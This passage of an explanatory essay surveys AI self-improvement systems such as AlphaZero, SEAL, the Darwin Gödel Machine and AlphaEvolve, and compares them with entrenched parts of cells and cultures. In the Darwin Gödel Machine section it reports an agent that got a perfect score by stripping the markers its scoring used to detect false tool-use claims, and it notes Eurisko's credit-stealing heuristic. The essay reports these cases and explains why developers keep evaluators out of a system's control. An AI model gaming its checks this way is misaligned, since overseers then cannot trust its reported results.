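The shallowest changes do not alter the model's weights. A model can write an answer, criticise it and write a better one, but the improvement normally disappears when the task ends. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) orders these changes by how long they last. Some methods adjust weights for a single session, while changes to the scaffold can accumulate indefinitely. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates methods that change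 a model's state from methods that only use more computing power on a question. A model that produces a hundred answers and picks the most common one may be right more often, but this does not improve the model for the next question.

Revision does not always improve even the current answer. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation with nine language models and seven language pairs. Revision improved the translations' fluency more than their faithfulness to the original. They also cite the finding that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse.

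Memory lets a system use what it learned from one task in later ones. A method called ReasoningBank, for example, extracts strategies from an agent's successes and failures and retrieves them when they seem relevant. The model itself labels each attempt as a success or failure, so it can store a bad strategy if a label is wrong.

A system can also improve the way it remembers. Agents on long tasks have to compress the record of their earlier work to fit into the model's context, the text it can process at one time. Zhou and colleagues describe how a method called ACON improves the guidelines for this compression. It looks for tasks that an agent completed with its full history but failed with a compressed one. The compressed version probably left out something important, so a model compares the two runs and rewrites the guidelines to preserve that kind of information. This is a meta-level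 change, although it affects only text.

Commenters on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, another version of Pope's post, argued at length about how much a model can gain from text alone. One thought that changing the weights could achieve things that filling the context could not. He suggested that no combination of sights and sounds could give someone a deep understanding of chemistry in ten minutes. Another replied that developers can usually train a model on what it has worked out in context, which moves the knowledge into the weights. If so, the context limits what a system can learn in one session, but not what it can learn over many rounds of training.

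### Training on its own games and notes

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, improved its weights without any human examples. Its neural network looks at a board position and produces a probability for each move and a prediction of the result. Training repeats four steps:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move, it uses the network to guide a search of about 800 possible continuations. The search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess.
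2. It records which moves the search preferred in each position, and who won.
3. A training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network's guesses come closer to the search's choices and its predictions come closer to the actual results.
4. The program uses the new network to guide its search in the next games.

If p gives the network's move probabilities and π the search's, v is the predicted result and z the actual one, training reduces

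(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

for each position, where the sum runs over the possible moves a. The full formula also includes a small penalty on large weights. The first term measures the error in predicting the winner, and the second is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's.

After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero was playing better than Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. Each new set of weights produced better games to learn from. But AlphaZero didn't improve how it learned, because the search procedure, the network's design and the training formula stayed as DeepMind had written them.

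This worked partly because a program can tell who has won a game far more easily than it can find winning moves. Another commenter on Pope's post argued that any system that learns by itself needs such a gap between judging and producing. Mathematicians have one too, since checking a proof is usually easier than finding it. Language models now have some equivalent of AlphaZero's training, though in 2023 commenters could still say they had basically none. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, often on artificial tasks that reward success, have begun to use at least as much computing power as the initial training on human text.

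In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues describe SEAL, a method that lets a language model write its own training material. The model reads a passage and writes a *self-edit*, such as a list of the passage's implications. A standard algorithm trains the model on that text, and the updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. An outer training loop rewards the self-edits that led to better answers, so the model also learns to write more useful ones.

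A model that trained on the passages alone answered 33.5% of the questions correctly. Adding its own notes raised this to 39.7% before the outer training and 47.0% after it. Notes by GPT-4.1, a much more capable model, raised it to 46.3%. The outer training therefore added about seven percentage points by making the model better at teaching itself.

In a second test, on visual puzzles, the model also chose some settings of the training algorithm, including the *learning rate*, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Its success rate rose from 20% before the outer training to 72.5% after it, though on a small set of puzzles that the researchers had selected as solvable. SEAL thus lets a model adjust part of the rule that changes its weights, but the researchers still wrote the algorithm and decided what to reward. They also found that learning new passages damaged the model's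 memory of earlier ones, so the gains did not fully accumulate.

### Programs that rewrite their scaffold

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with a short program called an improver. This program takes a piece of code and a scoring function, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The researchers then gave the improver its own source code to improve, and scored each new improver by how well it improved solutions to other problems.

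With GPT-4 as the language model, later improvers used more sophisticated strategies, such as keeping several promising solutions and combining them. They also beat the original improver on kinds of problem that were not used to develop them. With the weaker GPT-3.5, self-editing made the average results worse. Whether the loop improved results therefore depended on a language model it could not change, so Zelikman and colleagues did not consider it full recursive self-improvement.

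The *Darwin Gödel Machine* applies the idea to a complete coding agent. It keeps an *archive* of earlier agents and repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests a general improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it still works as a coding agent, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

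The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few descendants. An agent that solves a fraction α of its tasks and has n children gets the weight

w = 1 / [(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · (1 + n)]

and its chance of becoming the next parent is proportional to w. An agent that solves half its tasks and already has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves only 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be chosen.

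The first agent had one tool for running commands and another that could only rewrite whole files. Later agents could view part of a file, replace a single passage, and make several attempts at a problem before choosing one. Scores rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and, in a separate run, from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. The improved scaffolds also helped when the researchers connected them to other language models, so the gains were not all specific to one model.

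A comparison run without the archive made little progress. Each new agent had to build on the latest version, so one bad edit could harm every later agent. With the archive, the system could return to an older agent and try another direction. Some ancestors of the best agent had scored worse than their own parents. A rule that kept only improvements would have discarded them, but the archive kept them available to build on, roughly as a varied population keeps a range of traits available to a species.

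In the other comparison run, the original agent did all the editing, and the scores were lower. This is weaker evidence of recursive improvement than it seems, because the later reanalysis found no larger gains from edits made by better agents.

The agents could not change the language model's weights, the archive, the rule for picking parents or the tasks. In a side experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used their tools. One agent had no control over the scoring code but got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring relied on to detect such claims. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

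Later systems choose parents differently. An agent can do well on a benchmark and still have poor descendants, much as the fitter bacteria in one of Lenski's populations lost to a line that was better able to evolve. The Huxley Gödel Machine therefore judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes this measure as an estimate of a lineage's long-term fitness. Using it amounts to selecting for evolvability, which natural selection can do only when lineages last long enough to compete. The Mendel Gödel Machine adds something like recombination. It compares how agents from two lineages handled the same task and uses the differences to guide the next edit.

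### Rules that change rules

In the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, agents improve themselves by editing their own code, and their tasks also consist of editing code, so progress on the tasks can carry over to self-improvement. If the task is instead to review scientific papers, an agent may become a better reviewer without becoming a better programmer, and its gains might not help with the next edit. One solution is to let the system also edit the procedure that proposes changes.

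Douglas Lenat's program AM explored mathematics in the 1970s by making small changes to concepts and keeping the interesting ones. It rediscovered ideas such as prime numbers, then found less and less. Lenat thought it had slowed down because its heuristics could not change, so he wrote the heuristics of a later program, Eurisko, in a form that other heuristics could alter. Each had a rating based on how useful it had been.

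Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. Its unusual fleets won the American championship in 1981, and it won again the next year under different rules. Lenat guided the search and removed bad ideas as it ran, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit. Eurisko also produced a heuristic that did no useful work but raised its own rating by putting its name on other heuristics' discoveries.

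Lenat and John Seely Brown explained in 1984 why such programs slow down. AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp, which suits mathematics so well that a small change to a program often produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics needed much longer programs, and small changes usually broke them. In the formula for useful mutations, b was high for mathematical concepts and low for heuristics. Eurisko's format raised b by dividing each heuristic into meaningful parts, but not enough for the program to keep making discoveries. Lenat concluded that programs needed a lot more general knowledge, and he spent the following decades entering it by hand in the Cyc project.

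Language models supply much of the knowledge that Eurisko lacked. They are trained on large amounts of human code, so their edits work far more often than random ones. In the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, agents that edited their own code produced a working new version about half the time.

*Hyperagents* combines this advantage with Eurisko's openness. Each *hyperagent* is a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta-agent that can edit both parts, including its own code. The researchers tested hyperagents on programming, reviewing papers, designing rewards for simulated robots and marking mathematics. During these runs, the meta-agents gained features such as a lasting memory of earlier attempts and a way to track performance over time.

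The researchers then used hyperagents that had developed on other tasks to build graders for olympiad-level mathematics. These hyperagents made more progress than the original hyperagent did from the same starting point. A better paper reviewer would not help with grading mathematics, so the benefit must have come mostly from a better procedure for making changes. This is stronger evidence that the hyperagents had become better at making improvements than a higher score on the original tasks would be. The experiment shows that a better procedure can transfer, but not that the system can keep finding better ones, because additions such as a memory and a performance log are useful for almost any project but can be made only once. The underlying language model, which generated the ideas for every edit, also stayed the same.

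### Faster training

Changes to the training process could eventually improve the language model too. AI already helps with this through automated searches for network designs and training settings, and through chip-design tools. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, is the best-measured example.

An engineer gives AlphaEvolve a program, marks the sections it may change, and writes a function that scores the result. Google's Gemini language models then propose edits. AlphaEvolve runs each new program, stores the good ones, and gives the models some of them as examples for the next round. The scoring function must run automatically, so the method suits problems such as making code faster.

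One of its targets was a *kernel*, a small program that performs a basic operation on a chip. This one multiplied large grids of numbers during the training of Gemini itself. AlphaEvolve made it 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The formula from Engelbart's case explains why the second number is so much smaller. If p is the kernel's share of the original training time, the saving is

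p · (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01

so p is about 5%. A kernel that took no time at all would have shortened training by only about 5%. A training run of 100 days becomes a run of 99.

AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit in a forthcoming chip and found a better way to assign jobs to computers in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. The earlier systems in this section could not change any of these things.

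A 1% saving is small compared with the normal pace of the field. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year, so each year developers need a third as much computing power to reach the same performance. At that rate, the field achieves a 1% saving in a little over three days. But they attribute most of this progress to many small changes that build on one another. A system that found a new 1% saving every few days would match the pace of the whole field, and 69 such savings would halve the training time.

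The savings also have to feed back into AlphaEvolve. A faster kernel makes the next Gemini cheaper to train, but that model becomes more capable only if Google spends the savings on more training or experiments. A more capable Gemini might then propose better edits in AlphaEvolve. DeepMind's researchers described the gains so far as moderate and estimated that this cycle takes months. The loop reaches deeper than the one in *Hyperagents* because it can improve the underlying model, but people still connect its stages, and each pass takes much longer.

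### Proof instead of testing

All of these systems keep a change because it did well in some kind of test. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical program, the *Gödel machine*, that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful.

The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and its goal. The goal is to maximise u, the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. While one part of the program works on its tasks, another searches for proofs. The machine switches to a new version of itself once it has proved that

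u(switch now) > u(keep searching)

The right-hand side includes the value of any better version that the machine might find later. A successful proof therefore shows that switching is better than waiting, and Schmidhuber concluded that the machine would never get stuck with a change that looks good only in the short term. The switch can change any part of the machine's software, including the part that searches for proofs. No program in the earlier examples can rewrite as much of itself.

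The machine needs a complete description of itself, which seems paradoxical because the description would have to include itself. Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result from the theory of computation, to show that a program can obtain its own full code and simulate itself. The mathematician John von Neumann had found a similar solution for machines that build copies of themselves. Such a machine carries a description of everything in it except the description. It follows the description to build the copy's body, then duplicates the description. Cells likewise both follow the instructions in their DNA and copy the DNA. Current language models have no comparable access to themselves, since a complete description would have to include their weights.

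Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that some true statements have no proof from a given set of axioms, so the machine would have to ignore any useful change whose benefit it could not prove. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no procedure can decide, for every possible change, whether it is an improvement. Even so, a machine could in principle prove that many changes are useful.

The practical obstacles are more serious. Nobody can write axioms that predict which programming problems people will bring to a coding agent, or how its users will reply. Even in a fully specified world, the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. We also know of no way to work out from a language model's weights how a new instruction will affect its success on unfamiliar tasks, so developers have to test the instruction by running the model.

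Proof works for narrower claims. An engineer can prove that a simplified circuit computes the same function as the original, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that agents could use similar methods to repair critical parts of their own code safely. But such a proof only shows that the new part does the same job as the old one. To justify a new way of proposing edits, the machine would have to prove that the new way leads to better results.

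Practical systems therefore rely on samples. If an agent solves half of 200 tasks, the standard error of its score is 3.5 percentage points, so a real improvement of two points could easily go unnoticed. Detecting it 80% of the time with a standard significance test would take about 10,000 tasks for each version if the two sets of results were independent, and probably fewer if both versions attempted the same tasks. When a search compares dozens of agents, the highest score is also likely to be partly due to luck.

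## Why some parts are harder to change than others

Slow, noisy tests are only one reason a part may stay as it is. A process may have no access to the part, or so many other parts may depend on it that almost any change does damage. A better version may be unreachable through small steps that each help. The benefit may arrive too late to count, or go to someone else. People also keep some parts fixed on purpose. Several of these causes often affect the same part, so removing one may achieve little.

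### Access and dependence

A process has no access to a part if it cannot make a lasting change to that part. For example, practice changes a kitten's brain but not the DNA it will pass on. People could not edit their own genes until recently, and nobody can rewire specific neurons by deciding to. In AI, access depends mostly on permissions. An agent that sends its prompts to a model on another company's computers can rewrite its own tools, but it cannot change the model's weights.

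*Entrenchment* is a part's resistance to change because many other parts depend on it. The philosopher William Wimsatt developed the idea from the 1980s onwards under the name *generative entrenchment*. A feature that forms early in an embryo usually affects more of the body than one that forms late, so a random change to it is more likely to do harm. Selection removes most such changes, and while the feature stays the same, new features come to depend on it too. Wimsatt applied the same reasoning to culture, where people make old theories and conventions harder to replace by building on them. AI developers face entrenchment when they change chips, because much of their training software relies on libraries written for one manufacturer's hardware.

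Suppose that n parts depend on the one that changes, and that each of them keeps working with probability q. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that the change breaks nothing is

qⁿ

If q is 0.99, the chance that a change is harmless is about 90% for a part with ten dependents, 37% for one with 100, and one in 23,000 for one with 1,000. These figures are rough, because the effects on real dependents are not independent and an organism can survive some damage. A change becomes easier if fewer parts depend on the one that changes, if they depend on it less strictly, or if something adjusts them to match.

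In 2006, the biologists Eric Davidson and Douglas Erwin described a case of entrenchment in animal development. Networks of genes that switch one another on and off control how an animal's body forms. Davidson and Erwin argued that these networks contain *kernels*, small groups of genes that keep one another switched on and determine where a body part will form. Losing any one gene in a kernel usually prevents the part from forming. Sea urchins and starfish share a kernel for the tissue that becomes the gut, although their ancestors separated about 500 million years ago. Genes at the ends of the network, such as those that make a pigment, change much more freely because few other genes depend on them. This difference could explain why the basic body plans of animals have lasted since the Cambrian period while size and colour have varied enormously.

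However, a network may have stayed the same even though it could have changed. The roundworms *Caenorhabditis elegans* and *Pristionchus pacificus* build the same egg-laying organ with partly different signals. Evolution can sometimes replace early steps in development as long as the later steps still receive the inputs they depend on.

### The frozen accident

The genetic code is probably the most entrenched part of any cell. Each group of three letters, called a *codon*, stands for one of 20 amino acids or marks the end of a protein. There are 64 codons, so most amino acids have several, and serine has six. Molecules called *transfer RNAs* each recognise certain codons and carry a particular amino acid. A mutation in a transfer RNA can change what a codon means, so the code is entrenched for some reason other than being inaccessible to mutation.

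Francis Crick's *The Origin of the Genetic Code* (1968) gives the classic explanation of why the genetic code is hard to change. If a codon changes its meaning, every protein that uses it changes at once. Many of those proteins are highly evolved, so the cell would probably die unless many other mutations corrected them at the same time. At the original mutation rate of Lenski's bacteria, two given DNA letters would both change in about one of every 10²⁰ cell divisions. Giving a common codon a new meaning would require thousands of corrections.

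Crick thought that the genetic code could still change early in the history of life. The first cells made a few crude proteins from a few amino acids. A new amino acid could take over some codons if it helped one protein more than it harmed the others, and later mutations could then repair the harm. As cells came to make more proteins and more refined ones, each new amino acid disrupted more of them, until any further change would have done more harm than good. The resulting code may be "frozen at a local minimum", meaning that any small change would make it worse, even if a very different code would be better.

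The phrase "frozen accident" combines the claim that the genetic code cannot easily change with the claim that chance decided which codon got which amino acid. The second claim is more controversial, because similar amino acids tend to have similar codons. One rival view is that selection favoured this arrangement because it limits the damage from errors. Crick thought it arose because a new amino acid did the least harm when it replaced a similar one. Miyachi and Ichihashi (2026), in *Experimental verification of the error minimization theory using non-standard genetic codes*, tested artificial codes outside living cells and found no support for the error-limiting view, although their result applies only to the codes they tried. The first claim holds either way, because even an arbitrary code would be hard to change once thousands of proteins relied on it.

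Crick admitted that his theory was "too accommodating" and could loosely explain anything. But it suggests that the genetic code should change more easily in organisms with fewer proteins, and biologists can now check this.

### How some organisms changed the code

*gTranslate* (Chaumeil, Hugenholtz and Parks, 2026) reports that more than 99% of known species of bacteria and archaea use the standard bacterial code, but biologists have found alternative codes in more than 30 lineages of bacteria, eukaryotes and mitochondria. *A computational screen for alternative genetic codes in over 250,000 genomes* (Shulgina, Eddy and Koonin, 2021) describes three ways a codon could change its meaning without ruining most proteins.

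In the first, *codon capture*, the codon disappears before its meaning changes. *Comparative Plastid Genomics of Green-Colored Dinoflagellates Unveils Parallel Genome Compaction* sets out the steps for a codon in the plastids (the compartments that carry out photosynthesis) of some single-celled algae. The codon is AUA, written with the U that RNA has in place of T:

1. Mutations replace every AUA with another codon for the same amino acid, isoleucine.
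2. The plastid loses the transfer RNA that read AUA as isoleucine. This does no harm, because no AUA remains.
3. A transfer RNA appears that reads AUA as a different amino acid, methionine. This is harmless for the same reason.
4. Later mutations create new AUA codons, which now mean methionine.

None of these steps has to be useful. They only have to be harmless enough for chance to carry them through.

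In the second way, a codon has two meanings for a time. The yeast *Candida albicans* still reads CUG as serine about 97% of the time and as leucine the other 3%. Where the ambiguity is harmful, selection favours mutations that replace the codon. In the third, the cell first loses the ability to read a codon efficiently, which favours other codons with the same meaning. A different transfer RNA later takes over the disused codon. Shulgina and colleagues note that these processes can also work together.

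The pattern in bacteria fits Crick's argument quite well. Chaumeil and colleagues point out that bacteria that reassigned a stop codon tend to have small genomes and an unusual balance of DNA letters. *Genetic Code Evolution Reveals the Neutral Emergence of Mutational Robustness* attributes this to a "proteomic constraint", meaning that a change to the code does less damage in a cell that makes less protein. In the formula, n is smaller. But many of these bacteria live inside the cells of other organisms in small populations, where chance can spread mildly harmful mutations, so small genomes may be only part of the explanation.

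A codon is also easier to reassign if it is rare. Stop codons are rare because a gene needs only one, whereas it may use the same amino acid dozens of times. Before the survey by Shulgina and colleagues, every known reassignment in bacteria affected the stop codon UGA. They found the first bacterial cases that involved codons for an amino acid, arginine. Some of these were in genomes with so little G and C that codons such as CGG had become scarce.

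The genetic code has changed in organisms with larger genomes too. *Blastocrithidia*, a group of single-celled parasites, reassigned its stop codons wholesale, probably through a series of interdependent steps, according to *Comparative genomic analysis of trypanosomatid protists illuminates an extensive change*. The code is therefore not completely frozen, but Ribas de Pouplana, Torres and Rafels-Ybern (2017), in *What Froze the Genetic Code?*, still regard it as mostly immobile, given the diversity of life and the more than three billion years it has had to change.

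### Bacteria with 61 and 57 codons

People have now deliberately removed common codons from a genome. Fredens, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Total synthesis of Escherichia coli with a recoded genome*, replaced all four million letters of the genome of a strain of *E. coli* with synthetic DNA. Their strain, Syn61, does not use two of the six serine codons or one of the three stop codons. They replaced 18,214 codons with others of the same meaning, so the proteins stayed the same.

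Natural selection could hardly have followed the same path. For example, the designers changed the serine codon TCG to AGC. Making that change one letter at a time always produces a codon for another amino acid along the way, and a lineage would have to go through this at thousands of places.

The designers divided the genome into 37 fragments and swapped them into living bacteria, usually about 100,000 letters at a time. They then combined the finished sections by making bacteria transfer DNA to one another. Their design needed corrections at just seven positions. Several of the codons that were hard to replace lay in DNA that also regulates neighbouring essential genes, so changing their letters could affect more than the protein they specified. Syn61 took about 1.6 times as long to double as its parent strain.

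An experiment on the finished bacteria tested Crick's reasoning. The researchers gave Syn61 and its parent strain an artificial amino acid and the molecules needed to insert it wherever TCG occurred. This was extremely toxic to the parent strain but did not harm Syn61, because Syn61 had no TCG codons left and so nothing in it depended on the codon's old meaning.

The same laboratory in Cambridge announced Syn57 in 2025. According to MRC LMB's *Syn57 represents a new chapter in the genetic code of life*, this strain does without four serine codons, two of the four alanine codons and one stop codon, which required more than 101,000 replacements. The researchers again recoded the genome in fragments and repaired regions that were difficult to recode or slowed growth. The New York Times (2025) reports that Syn57 takes four hours to double, compared with about one hour for ordinary *E. coli*.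 With unlimited food, a single ordinary cell would have almost 17 million descendants after a day, and a Syn57 cell would have 64. Syn57 survives because the laboratory does not make it compete with ordinary *E. coli*, which would quickly outgrow it.

Wesley Robertson, who helped lead the work, told The New York Times that Syn57's survival made him favour Crick's theory. Its survival is good evidence that bacteria can live without the full set of codons, but weaker evidence that the original assignments were accidental, because its slow growth could mean that the spare codons are useful, or only that the repairs are incomplete.

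The designers made their changes in stages because the bacteria had to survive each replacement. Their advantage was that they could continue through thousands of changes that brought no benefit, and some that slowed growth, because they wanted a result that would exist only at the end. Codon capture, a natural process, also removes a codon before giving it a new meaning, but only mutation and chance drive it, so it works best for codons that are already rare.

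A part can therefore be nearly unchangeable for one improver and only difficult to change for another. *Thawing out frozen metabolic accidents* extends Crick's term to other cell processes that seem unchangeable because several interdependent parts would have to change together. Genetic engineers may be able to change some of these too, but they still have to find many problems by trial and error. Selection can also improve on their work. When researchers let an earlier recoded strain of *E. coli* evolve, it acquired mutations that corrected some of the damage from its redesign.

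### Keyboards and driving on the right

Culture also has standards that are hard to change one person at a time. The economist Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the best-known example in 1985. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew how to use them. August Dvorak patented another layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments in which the cost of retraining typists on it was soon recovered. David argued that QWERTY was *locked in*, meaning that an inferior standard survived because nobody gained by switching alone.

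Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged this in 1990. They found the Navy study poorly documented and pointed out that Dvorak may have been involved in it. In a 1956 government study, typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the new layout. Other tests suggested that Dvorak's layout was at most slightly faster. If retraining takes 100 hours and the new layout is 5% faster, a typist has to use it for 2,000 hours to make up that time.

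Most computers now let users change their keyboard layout in the settings without waiting for anyone else, but very few people do. This suggests that the time needed to relearn typing and the small benefit of switching deter people more than the need to coordinate does. QWERTY is entrenched, but it is a doubtful example of a much worse standard that survives because nobody will switch first.

The side of the road people drive on is a purer case. A driver who switches alone is likely to cause a crash, so a country can't change sides through a series of small steps that each help. Sweden drove on the left until 1967, although its neighbours drove on the right and most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of voters rejected a change. Parliament approved it anyway in 1963. Workers then prepared about 360,000 road signs, and bus companies bought new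 buses or moved the doors on their old ones to the other side. Early on 3 September 1967, all traffic stopped, crossed to the right and set off again.

The switch took minutes, but preparing for it took four years and required a government that could give everyone the same instruction. People had to adjust the dependent parts to match, as they did with the recoded bacteria. In natural selection, no authority can make every gene change at the same time.

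### Late benefits and slow tests

Some changes would eventually help but are lost before they can. Selection among lineages and the archive of the *Darwin Gödel Machine* can both preserve such changes, but a mutation that reduces fitness at first usually disappears before it becomes useful. Scientific research has a similar problem, because most of its benefits go to people other than those who do it. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created. Governments and universities therefore pay for much research that no company would fund. In AI, a company that builds a better public test of its models pays the full cost, but its competitors can use the test too.

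The time a test takes limits how often a process can try again. A mutation in *E. coli* can go through a generation of selection in less than an hour, whereas an elephant takes more than ten years to reach breeding age. A school reform may take just as long to show its effects on adult life, and by then the economy and the schools will have changed for other reasons.

*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) describes testing as the most time-consuming part of self-improvement for AI systems. A program with n on/off switches has 2ⁿ possible combinations of settings, so each addition can double the number of states that might contain a fault. Turchin also cites a chess programmer's estimate that it takes more than 10,000 games to confirm that a new version is 1% better, for example by winning 5,050 games and losing 4,950. That margin could easily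 be luck, and confirming the gain convincingly would take about 40,000 games if none are drawn.

Turchin also expects a system that surpasses people to run short of tasks of known difficulty to test itself on. It could play against copies of itself, as AlphaZero did, but this shows only which copy is stronger. In some games version A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so a program could defeat its predecessor every time and still make no overall progress.

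### Easy to write, hard to improve

A part of a system is *writable* if the system can change it and make the change last. It is *improvable* if the system can also find changes that make it better, using the resources it has. A part can be writable without being improvable, and this is clearest in AI systems because they have access to more of their own parts than cells or people do.

A program can overwrite billions of a language model's weights in seconds, but nobody can tell by looking at them which ones to change to make the model a better researcher. Training gets around this by calculating, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error on a set of examples. Developers can then improve the model in small steps, but only towards goals they can turn into examples and scores, and no such score yet captures good research.

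Researchers can sometimes edit weights more directly. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues found where a language model stored certain facts and changed them one at a time, for example making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Akshat Gupta and colleagues reported in 2024 that as such edits accumulated, models forgot earlier edits and became worse at unrelated tasks. The same weights contribute to many abilities, so they are hard to change for much the same reason as a gene with many effects.

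A model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections, is also easy to rewrite, because a few lines of code define it. But weights trained for one architecture seldom work in a very different one, so developers usually have to train the new model from scratch. They can save money by testing designs on small models first, although the best design at a small scale may not be the best at a larger one. They can also train the new model to imitate the old one, which keeps some of what the old model learned.

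Hardware takes longer still. The chipmaker TSMC announced its first plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. An AI system might design a better chip in a week and still wait years for a factory that could make it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power available per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, more slowly than algorithms have gained efficiency. Physical limits and investment also affect these rates, but the rates fit the pattern that software improves faster than hardware.

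### Changing the evaluator

People keep some parts fixed even though they could change them. The German constitution forbids amendments that would abolish the protection of human dignity. Medical researchers register what a drug trial will measure before they see the results, so that they cannot choose whichever measure looks best. Natural selection cannot choose to keep a part fixed. Its nearest equivalent is DNA repair, which protects the whole genome because most changes do harm. Developers of self-modifying AI systems usually prevent the systems from changing their evaluators.

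Designers have good reason to keep the evaluator out of the system's control. A single line of code can make an evaluator return a perfect score, and the agent that removed the markers from its own record did something close to that. Once a system changes its evaluator, the evaluator no longer measures what it did before, even if the change is honest. If an agent scores 80% on a test, replaces it with a harder and more realistic one, and then scores 60%, the two scores do not show whether the agent got better or worse.

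One remedy is to run the old and new agents on both tests. This separates the change in the agent from the change in the test, but it does not show which test is better. If the agent chooses between the tests by its existing standards, it may carry any mistakes in those standards into the new test. The choice needs evidence from outside both tests, such as whether users' programs work.

In 2019 metrologists, the scientists who maintain units of measurement, redefined the kilogram through a constant of nature. For the previous 130 years the standard had been a metal cylinder kept in a vault near Paris. Over a century, the cylinder and its official copies drifted apart by about 50 micrograms, and nobody could tell which had changed. After several laboratories had checked the constant's value by different methods, the metrologists set it so that the new unit agreed with the old one as closely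 as they could measure. AI developers have no constant of nature to measure good research against, so they have to rely more heavily on people and on tests that the system cannot edit.

The ratings in the table are rough judgements of what each process can do to its own parts, so genetic engineering does not count as access for natural selection. The first rating in each cell is for access and the second is for ease of improvement.

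| Part | Natural selection | Human culture | AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | High, moderate: mutations often alter repair genes, but a higher mutation rate helps only up to a point | Partial, moderate: people can teach methods of invention, but cannot adjust the neurons that produce ideas | High, moderate: a system can rewrite its prompts at once, but much better proposals usually need a better model |
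| Test | Partial, low: organisms alter their surroundings, but seldom in ways that make selection more accurate | High, moderate: people can design better trials, but some results take decades | High if developers allow it, low: one edit can change every score, but checking a new test requires outside evidence |
| Store | High, moderate: mutation can reach every gene, but changes to those with many dependents mostly do harm | High, high: anyone can correct a text, although shared standards need coordination | High, mixed: tests can check new code quickly, but nobody can read off which weights to change |
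| Machinery | High, low: mutations can alter the genetic code, but thousands of proteins depend on it | Partial, mixed: people can reform institutions, but have little direct control over brains | Partial, low: AI can help to design chips, but factories take years to build |
| Rule | None, none: fitter variants spread wherever organisms inherit differences that affect reproduction | High, moderate: people can change customs of criticism, but only if many others join in | High, low: the training algorithm is a short program, but a full trial needs a new training run |

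## Tests for strong self-improvement, and where the system's boundary lies

Many AI agents can rewrite their own prompts and tools, but researchers disagree about which of these agents improve themselves in a strong sense. Some definitions depend on which part changes, and others on how much people help or how long the gains continue. The system's boundary is also unclear, because a laboratory may improve itself even if none of its models does.

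### Yampolskiy's three levels

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sorted programs that change themselves into three levels:

1. *Self-modification* changes a program's code without making the program better. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite themselves to escape detection and then do exactly what they did before.
2. *Self-improvement*, which Yampolskiy also calls weak self-improvement, adjusts a program to its task or surroundings. The underlying algorithm stays much the same, and after some easy early gains the improvements become smaller and rarer.
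3. *Recursive self-improvement*, or strong self-improvement, can replace the algorithm with a completely different one, and can do so many times. Each new version should be better than the original at improving later versions.

In 2015 he knew of no working software that improved itself recursively.

Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky define "weak" and "strong" self-improvement differently. Yudkowsky's weak kind can speed up for a long time because existing content helps to produce more. Yampolskiy's weak kind doesn't need this feedback, and he expects it to slow down. He expects strong self-improvement to continue, with larger and larger improvements, which Yudkowsky's definition doesn't require. Eurisko fits Yudkowsky's definition of strong self-improvement but not Yampolskiy's, because it stalled.

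An optimising compiler shows the same difference. Yampolskiy imagines running such a compiler, which speeds up other programs, on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second another 3%, for a total of about 24%. After a few more passes it would find nothing left to improve. The compiler would then finish its work sooner, but it would not have learned any new ways to speed up a program.

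Yampolskiy also doesn't count extra resources as recursive improvement. A system that buys more memory may perform better, but it has not become better at improving itself. To count, it would have to design a faster kind of memory.

### What the definitions of 2026 add

Chen and colleagues classified 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what the system improves and by who checks the improvement. Their categories for what improves are behaviour during use (393 papers), the model's training (340), the evaluator (318) and AI research itself (139). The other 60 papers cover theory, limits and safety. There are three grades of loop closure:

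- *Human-in-the-loop*: a person reviews each change.
- *Human-on-the-loop*: an automatic signal, such as a software test, guides the changes, while people audit the results and decide what to release.
- *Closed loop*: the system proposes, checks and applies changes without human review.

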